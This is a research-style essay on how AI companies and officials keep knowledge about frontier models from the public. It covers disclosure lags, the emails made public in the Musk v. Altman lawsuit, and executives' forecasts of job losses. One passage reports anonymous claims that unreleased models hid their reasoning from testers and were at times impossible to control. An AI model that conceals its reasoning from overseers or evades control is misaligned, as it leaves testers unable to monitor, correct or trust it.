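# The gap between private and public deliberation about near-term AI

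## Who knows what about AI, and why much of it stays private

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test and use their newest models for weeks or months before customers can, and during that time they increasingly brief government officials. The public and most elected politicians usually hear of a model when the company announces it. On 24 June 2026, for example, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, discussed a model called GPT-5.6 with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI announced the model two days later but released it only to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Everyone else got access on 9 July.

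Complaints about secrecy in AI tend to conflate the gaps in knowledge, belief and decisions that separate people like Altman and Lutnick from everyone else.

AI companies know more than the public about what models can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Acharya and Delaney treated this as typical in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, writing that companies increasingly keep systems internal that are considerably ahead of their public ones. By late March 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was privately warning officials about the hacking ability of its unreleased Mythos model, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

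The belief gap between AI insiders and the public is mainly about AI's future. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. But about a quarter of each group thought a current system could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this in 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if privileged access explained the difference, it should also show in the answers about the present. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Anthropic's staff often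 get to try unreleased models, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes, and someone who has seen several generations of models arrive may have learned more about the rate of progress than about current abilities. Staff also have a motive to believe in AI's future, because their company's value depends on it.

A second part of the belief gap is the difference between what the same people say in public and in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear among colleagues. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making models pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with him. The claim is hard to confirm with a survey, and for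 now it rests on the accounts of people who heard the private conversations.

The decision gap concerns what companies and officials settle without public debate. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that no framework for such reviews existed yet. The administration later briefed a handful of firms on one but declined to publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. It was still secret in October, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

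Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A company may publish every test result for a model while the public still doesn't know how officials chose the model's first customers. Anthropic published its employees' expectations without persuading anyone to agree with them.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when its developer builds it. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but experts dispute the definition. OpenAI's mission statement refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", while Altman has said that AGI is "not a super useful term". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) collects several more definitions from a policy forum, including AI that can "automate the process of automation". When OpenAI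 released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people could eventually see it as the start of AGI, as Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Nobody can say when OpenAI "knew" this without first defining AGI.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Journalists often use the word for less capable systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), for example, applies it to any model beyond human-level intelligence. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on the economy and society would rival those of the industrial revolution. Because the term is defined by effects rather than abilities, AI could in principle be transformative without being superintelligent.

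*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own model for real work, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from the testing organisation Apollo Research, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Outsiders worry most about *automated AI research*, in which AI does the research and engineering that produce better AI. Researchers call it *recursive self-improvement* when each generation helps to build the next. OpenAI assesses its models for this ability and publishes the outcome in a *system card*, which reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, but at "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

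The knowledge gap matters even if the public eventually gets the product, because a company can use a model internally and benefit from it, or lose control of it, before any customer knows it exists.

### Measuring the lag

*Disclosure lag* is the time between insiders learning a fact and the public being able to learn it. Four dates are enough to compute it and to see who held the information along the way: the date when insiders knew (I), when officials heard (G), when selected firms heard (F) and when the public could find out (P). The lag is P − I, and it splits into stages:

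P − I = (G − I) + (F − G) + (P − F)

G − I is the time when only the company knew. F − G is the time when officials also knew but other firms did not, and P − F is the selected firms' head start.

Axios reported that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the limited release began on 26 June (*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The broad release followed on 9 July (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

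| Who | Date in 2026 | Days before broad release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff (I) | before about 26 May | more than 44 |
| Federal officials (G) | about 26 May | about 44 |
| Some 20 approved companies (F) | 26 June | 13 |
| Everyone (P) | 9 July | 0 |

The total is therefore at least six weeks. The exact figure is unknown because the date when OpenAI's staff first had a working version is missing, and that is usually the hardest date to find.

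The answer also depends on which fact one has in mind. Anyone could learn from the announcement on 26 June that GPT-5.6 existed and that OpenAI rated its hacking ability below the "critical" level. For a person who wanted to know only those facts, the minimum falls to about 31 days. The news outlet The Information had reported the limited rollout a day earlier, from a leaked memo by Altman, so the public heard of the model before the chosen firms received it.

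Sometimes it is unclear which model a briefing was about. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs said Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers on a new family of models, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Altman had met lawmakers by 30 July, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out five weeks later and was probably the subject, but that is a guess from the timing.

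Lags were longer in the past. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates that about seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's main training run and its release, and that o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, was kept secret for ten months. These figures have different starting points from the one for GPT-5.6. GPT-4 had not been thoroughly tested when its training run ended, so OpenAI spent part of those seven months finding out what the model could do.

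### Why insiders keep quiet

Competition is the most obvious reason. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so publishing it permanently gives up the protection. In AI, the valuable secret may be as short as the fact that a certain training method works, since a rival who knows this can stop trying the alternatives. An essay in AI Frontiers, also titled *The Hidden AI Frontier*, adds that a company whose own AI speeds up its research has a strong reason to guard that advantage. Even short delays matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But competition keeps methods private much more than products, because it also pushes companies to release finished models,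 which earn nothing from customers until they are on sale.

Security is another reason to keep knowledge private, even for people with nothing to sell. Publishing a software flaw shows attackers where to strike before users have installed a fix, so security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix is released or a deadline passes, commonly 90 days. This practice is harder to follow when an AI model finds flaws in many programs at once, because there is no single maker to tell. The model's developer has to choose which governments, banks and software firms to tell first, and everyone else stays exposed for longer. Publishing a detailed account of what an unreleased model can do would also help spies judge whether it is worth stealing.

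Legal liability affects what people write down as much as what they publish. If a product causes harm, an internal memo predicting that harm can help a plaintiff show that the company knew. Lawyers therefore advise staff to keep speculation about dangers out of email, and advise companies to say little beyond what the law requires. If a company has public shareholders, they can also sue over a forecast that turns out wrong. It is hard to judge how much of AI companies' silence comes from these legal risks, because a company that stays quiet on legal advice rarely says so.

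People also speak more freely when they won't be quoted by name. The Federation of American Scientists held its forum on AGI in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. About 80 people attended, including two members of Congress, and a public summary, mostly without names, appeared in January 2026. The best evidence that such protection changes what people say comes from central banking. In 1993 the committee that sets US interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) also found more conformity, but it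 found that less experienced members came better prepared and concluded that the overall effect of publishing transcripts was positive.

Coxon's account of executives who try "to sound sensible" suggests that they fear ridicule. Someone who tells a reporter that software may end human life risks losing credibility on every other subject, so the speaker softens the claim, and the softened version becomes the public record. Officials also fear that frank warnings will cause panic, though research on disasters gives this little support. In *Elites and Panic*, Lee Clarke and Caron Chess (2008) drew on decades of studies that found mass panic to be rare, and argued that leaders who expect it withhold information people need to act sensibly.

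Silence can also lead to more silence. Social psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold it. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking at the university and how comfortable the average student was. The students rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. They had believed other students' outward ease was real, while feigning the same ease themselves. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), used a similar idea to explain why regimes that seem secure can collapse in weeks once a few people speak out.

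Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a very small difference within a group can change how many people speak. Suppose that ten executives share a worry. One will voice it regardless, another once one colleague has spoken, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the executive who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first speaks, although the ten are just as worried as before. An outsider who hears only that executive cannot tell whether the other nine disagree.

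Pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers privately think, is hard to demonstrate in the AI industry because the evidence from 2026 fits a competitive race at least as well. AI leaders increasingly describe a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and they ask governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They may know what their rivals think and still keep building because whoever slows down first loses ground. If executives were merely mistaken about each other, publishing their real opinions would change their behaviour, whereas executives caught in a race could all say publicly that they are frightened and carry on building. By late 2026 many had said so and were still building, so the race seems to explain their conduct better. Mistaken beliefs about colleagues may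 still explain why the warnings took so long to come.

### Arguments for confidentiality and for openness

Someone can make a good case for confidentiality and still believe that the public should know eventually. The case is that controlling who learns first can prevent harm. Everyone is safer if those who defend hospitals and power grids get a dangerous tool before criminals do. Early information is also often wrong, since an unfinished model may gain or lose abilities before release, and a false alarm uses up attention needed for a real one. Officials also depend on companies' goodwill. If a company expected every briefing to reach the newspapers, it would give fewer of them, and the government would know less. One policy option from the Capitol forum was a set of "trusted" channels through which AI developers could share information with the government.

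Advocates of openness answer that people who bear a risk should have some say in it, and that insiders are poor judges of their own work. *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse* (1999), a lecture by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, adds that secrecy lets officials hide their mistakes and gives more influence to well-connected interests, since they are the ones who have access. OpenAI itself made similar complaints about the release of GPT-5.6. It agreed to the limited preview as a short-term step but objected to it as a default, saying it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the defenders of computer systems. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, described the government's handling of Anthropic's models that same month as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

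The argument for openness is stronger in one respect for models that companies use only internally, because no customer or independent tester will come across a fault by using them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report what a model can do, how they use it, what safeguards it has and who oversees it. Companies could report all of this without publishing training methods or unrepaired flaws. The two sides disagree less about publishing such details than about whether the public should know that a dangerous ability exists, how soon it should be told, and who should decide.

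### The sceptical reading

Some well-informed people think that insiders have little of importance to hide, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Buck estimates that, for someone who wants to make AI go well, a job inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as a crystal ball that sees two and a half months ahead. Employees get early access only to their own company's secrets, and competition leads companies to release most new models soon after testing. Employees can also be badly wrong about their own work. For example, ChatGPT's success surprised the people who had built it. Buck calls his figure a guess. He talks to company staff all the time, so a member of the public or of Congress would presumably gain more from the job than he would.

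Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has similar evidence. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Others soon work out or copy whatever the leading companies know about building such models. But the comparison excludes models the companies have never released, so it puts a limit on how long a secret lasts, but not on how far ahead the unreleased models are.

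Other sceptics doubt that hidden abilities matter as much as insiders suppose. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is transformative but expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on the models. If so, someone who understands hospitals or courts may foresee AI's effects better than someone who has seen an unreleased model. An earlier essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil, argued that technical expertise is no reason to give insiders' views more weight, since universities have as much of it as companies.

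Reports from inside the companies count against this. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI hid their reasoning from testers and were at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot test the models. Buck expects his figure to hold only for a while. If one company's AI began to speed up its research and the company got well ahead of its rivals, it would have less reason to release anything, and two months of inside knowledge would cover far more progress than it does now. The public might then join the discussion only after the company had made irreversible choices.

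## OpenAI's early plans and the lawsuit that made them public

A dispute among OpenAI's founders made public an unusually full private record of an AI company's early planning. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, started OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. He left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. Both sides then released emails about who should control AGI, how much to publish and how to fund the work. Anyone can now compare these emails with what OpenAI was telling the public at the time.

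### Openness in public and in private

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. A month later he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. They would keep discussing which work to open-source. By November he was planning bylaws that required the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

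OpenAI did not mention these reservations in its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, where it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, promising that all of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted and attacked that promise in *Should AI Be Open?*. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal-level to superhuman intelligence very quickly. If that happened, he argued, a careful team that published its designs and then paused to test them would already have given those designs to a team that wouldn't pause.

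On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email that linked to the essay. Sutskever largely accepted its logic. He replied that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as AI gets closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". To him, the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was fine not to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

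The remark about recruitment is the most awkward part, because OpenAI had presented its openness as a matter of principle. But the founders did not treat the rest as a secret. In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that it was for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

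OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017 included the aim to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings year by year and shows that this aim was gone in 2018. The US tax authority can use the mission statement in these filings to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter that said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. An attentive reader could have known by then that OpenAI expected to share less, but not that its leaders had discussed this three weeks after the launch.

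### Who would control AGI

The founders were more guarded about money. The launch announcement said funders were committing $1 billion. Musk had urged that figure so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI later said the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. In early 2017 the founders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year.

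On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo called "The business of building AGI". He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years, and he thought the hardware could cost less than $10 billion in total. Some of his shorter-term forecasts were badly wrong. Robotics was not "completely solved" by 2020, and OpenAI did not eliminate adversarial examples (images altered to fool an AI) by the end of August 2017. His forecast of convincing chatbots within three years was closer. Publishing the memo in 2017 would have shown the public what OpenAI's leaders believed, but it would also have misled people about robotics.

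Nine days later Brockman sent Musk a three-step path. OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018. The third step was "Government project", with question marks in place of a date.

The founders spent that August and September negotiating over the for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the equity, the chief executive post and initial control, though he wrote that this control would "change quickly" as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected by email that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had swayed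 them and that they had hidden their concerns for fear of losing both men. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later.

If the founders were right about AGI, they were negotiating over power that would affect everyone. OpenAI's staff heard about some of the negotiations, but the public heard nothing. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported that Altman thought Brockman and Sutskever were telling the team too much. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI explained that his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI. This was true but incomplete. Musk had also lost a fight for control, called OpenAI's path one of "certain failure" and proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

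On 18 April 2018, OpenAI's Jack Clark told a House subcommittee that a "dramatic future" lay ahead and that he would concentrate on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). Five days later, Zilis relayed to Musk news from Altman that the rapid improvement of OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 was apparently making people inside the company worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. The worry may have been too new or too vague to put in testimony, but a committee interested in forecasting would have wanted to know about it.

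OpenAI announced its for-profit company, which capped investors' returns, on 11 March 2019. Twenty months earlier, the founders had first agreed that the non-profit might no longer be the right structure.

### How a lawsuit brings documents out

The complaint that begins a US civil suit is normally public from the day it is filed. It contains only allegations, but it gives the defendant a reason to answer in public. Musk filed his first complaint in a California state court at the end of February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had in effect become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). Within a week, without a court order, OpenAI published the "less open" email to show that Musk had agreed with it. The main text of OpenAI's post ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, but the full email appeared at the bottom of the page.

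Musk dropped that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. The next step, discovery, lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The documents go to the opposing lawyers, often under a confidentiality order, and the public sees them only if someone files them as exhibits. A party can ask the judge to seal an exhibit, but it generally needs compelling reasons if the exhibit bears on the central issues of the case, and a judge can later unseal it. At trial, witnesses have to explain the documents in open court.

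Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal through discovery and quoted it in a filing in January 2026. The trial opened in Oakland in late April. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required the lawyers to make admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. each day. The court began streaming live audio on 4 May.

Brockman testified that Musk, on leaving OpenAI, told him Tesla would keep its work on AGI secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to techyes' *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026). Brockman was a defendant recalling an eight-year-old conversation with the man suing him, so the claim needs support from someone else. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive evidence among the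 documents and said the case depended on which man to believe.

The lawsuit made the founders' papers public, but the court has not ruled on whether they broke a promise. On 18 May, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, and Musk said he would appeal, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He had asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026).

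By then some of the papers were more than eight years old. The second document in the table comes from a large batch of messages that OpenAI released in December 2024 to answer one of Musk's filings.

| Document | Written | Public | Disclosure lag | Who released it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's "less open" email | 2 January 2016 | 5 March 2024 | 8 years 2 months | OpenAI, answering the first complaint |
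| Sutskever's memo on building AGI | 12 July 2017 | 13 December 2024 | 7 years 5 months | OpenAI, answering a later filing |
| Brockman's journal (extracts) | autumn 2017 | January 2026 | about 8 years | Musk's lawyers, after discovery |

The main facts became public long before the documents did. OpenAI's expectation that it would publish less stayed private for 27 months, until the 2018 charter disclosed it, and the for-profit plan stayed private for 20 months. The lawsuit added the founders' reasons and their doubts about one another. This information would have been most useful before 2019, while OpenAI was still choosing its structure.

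### The removal of Sam Altman

Sutskever's distrust of Altman resurfaced six years after the 2017 email. On 17 November 2023 he and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Altman was back. On 25 November Steve Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Musk still wanted to know what had scared Sutskever so much.

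The reasons for Altman's firing came out piecemeal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. That May Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Few other insiders spoke openly at the time, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the equity of departing employees who criticised the company.

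Musk's lawsuit then produced evidence that neither OpenAI nor the former directors had published. Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Much of the memo's support was screenshots from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so the memo is more reliable evidence of what the directors had read than of what Altman had done.

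At the trial, Zilis, who had sat on OpenAI's board until early 2023, testified that she had been uneasy about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested (Field and Lopatto, 2026). After Altman's removal, even she texted him that she had "no idea what's going on".

OpenAI has published WilmerHale's conclusions but not the evidence behind them, so outsiders can't tell which of the directors' complaints the lawyers thought were true. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes reporting in which some board members said that doubts about "the integrity of the report", apparently WilmerHale's, might call for another investigation. Musk's case was about donations and the for-profit company, so the court didn't need to decide whether the board had been right.

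### What a lawsuit leaves out

Lawyers look for passages that help their client. When Musk's side quoted Brockman's journal, OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked lines that meant something different in context. In one of OpenAI's examples, Musk's filing said that in 2017 he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", but in the longer passage he talks about moving from a non-profit to a type of for-profit corporation.

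OpenAI also had a point about some of the journal. One entry said it would be "wrong to steal" the non-profit, which on its own reads like a confession about the later company. Elizabeth Lopatto (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that he, Altman and Sutskever had been discussing whether to remove Musk from the board, and that he and Sutskever decided against it. It is harder to think of a context that would help with other entries. In one, quoted by the website 3dtested, Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI's own releases need the same caution. OpenAI correctly presents the September 2017 email as a stand against one man's control of AGI, but its summary omits the email's confession about money.

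Judges also keep some matters out of testimony. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that OpenAI's witnesses could say they had negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but could not describe the specifics or what the attorneys general decided. The excluded details concern the part of the story that involved public officials. A freedom-of-information suit might obtain the officials' records, but it cannot obtain a company's internal email.

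A settlement can stop disclosure altogether. When Musk moved to drop Apple from a separate suit against Apple and OpenAI, a judge refused to let even OpenAI see the settlement terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). If the court had ruled before trial that Musk sued too late, that would have similarly limited disclosure in the OpenAI case, since there would have been no trial exhibits or testimony.

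The released documents still have gaps. In OpenAI's copy of Brockman's three-step path, black bars cover the lines after "Government project". In December 2018, Altman offered to tell Musk about OpenAI's fundraising and hardware plans but said he would rather not put either in an email. Musk suggested meeting in San Francisco that Wednesday, and the published emails do not record what they discussed.

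## Warnings about job losses from AI

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, gave his forecast about jobs to reporters, whereas OpenAI's founders had kept their early forecasts about AGI in private emails. In an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said AI companies and the government needed to stop "sugar-coating" this, and that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen". The reporters added that lawmakers either didn't understand the danger or didn't believe in it.

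Amodei was giving an opinion about the future, so nobody can say when insiders "knew" it or calculate a disclosure lag. It is still possible to ask whether executives told the public what they told each other, and how accurate the forecast has been so far.

### What executives said in private

The Axios reporters wrote that other leading AI executives had privately told them they shared this concern. They also wrote that chief executives were afraid to talk about it, although all of the scores they had spoken to were trying to work out when AI could replace workers at scale. The reporters didn't name any of these executives. The only private hiring rule they disclosed was at Axios itself, where managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could fill it.

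There is firmer evidence that Amodei himself had long discussed the subject in private. While still at OpenAI, he suggested in an internal Slack discussion that immersive video games might help prevent unrest if AI left millions of people without work. The Wall Street Journal first reported the exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games*. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so the exchange took place more than four years before the Axios interview.

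Some employers' plans have also become public. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that teams must show why AI couldn't do the work before they asked for more people. He published the memo when he heard it was leaking. The following month Marianne Lake, a senior JPMorgan executive, told investors that she expected AI to help cut the number of operations staff in her division by about 10%. In October The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents in which planners expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033 and considered avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" in public. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view. The documents concerned warehouses rather than offices, but they are the clearest example of a large employer planning for fewer workers while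 considering how to avoid saying so.

The claim that chief executives were afraid to speak may never have been true of most of them, and it was soon out of date. Within three weeks of the interview, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said openly that AI would mean "fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *How AI Will Reshape the World of Work*).

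The reasons companies give for layoffs are a poor guide to their real ones. Microsoft cut 15,000 jobs in 2025 and called this "organizational changes", according to Romero. But companies can also exaggerate AI's role. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in spring 2026 while planning to spend at least $125 billion, mostly on AI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* quotes Sophia Velastegui, once Microsoft's chief AI officer, as saying that layoffs can offset the cost of AI and that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any cut. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 AI-linked job cuts in 2025, but its count depends on the reasons employers give.

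### The public argument

In September 2025 Amodei went to Washington with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had testified to Congress for OpenAI in 2018. Their meetings with lawmakers and officials were private, but they told a small group of reporters that they would press for a federal policy on job automation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025).

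Amodei repeated his warning with more hedging at a conference during the same trip. He said "you can't be sure" when progress is this fast, but he thought the outcome likely enough to warn people about. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, answered that the government didn't have to hold the hand of every displaced worker. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) describes proposals from two Democrats. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency to employ young people for a few years so that their skills didn't decay, and Senator Mark Kelly wanted technology companies to pay into a trust fund for workers. In July 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and the workforce, where one witness complained that the public debate was too narrow (*Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, 2026).

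Amodei's emphasis varied. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. On 5 May, sharing a stage with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, he sounded much more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive.

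He was combining Amdahl's law with the Jevons paradox. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person still has to do the rest, output per person can rise at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times. The Jevons paradox comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper legal work might likewise attract so many new clients that law firms need more lawyers.

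Whether it does so depends on demand. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work and clients want twelve times as much, firms need 20% more lawyers. If clients want only three times as much, firms need 70% fewer. Demand takes time to grow, and Amodei said in the same appearance that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause big disruption. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, thought this caveat undercut the hopeful part of his remarks.

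Later that month, senior figures at the two leading AI companies disagreed in public. Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Both men could see unreleased models and their own companies' data on how customers used AI, so their disagreement suggests that such access does not settle the question.

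By June Amodei was warning about job losses again, writing in a policy essay that large and lasting losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He proposed wage insurance, tax breaks for employers who keep staff and, if demand for human labour fell permanently, a basic income.

Lichtenberg suggested two explanations for the softer tone in May. Amodei might have learned something new, or gloomy forecasts might have become too damaging while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and facing new regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) repeats a third from Business Insider, that AI leaders in general became more upbeat as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The dates only partly fit this explanation. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The hopeful remarks came four weeks before the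 filing, but the renewed warning came after it.

### Whether the forecast is marketing

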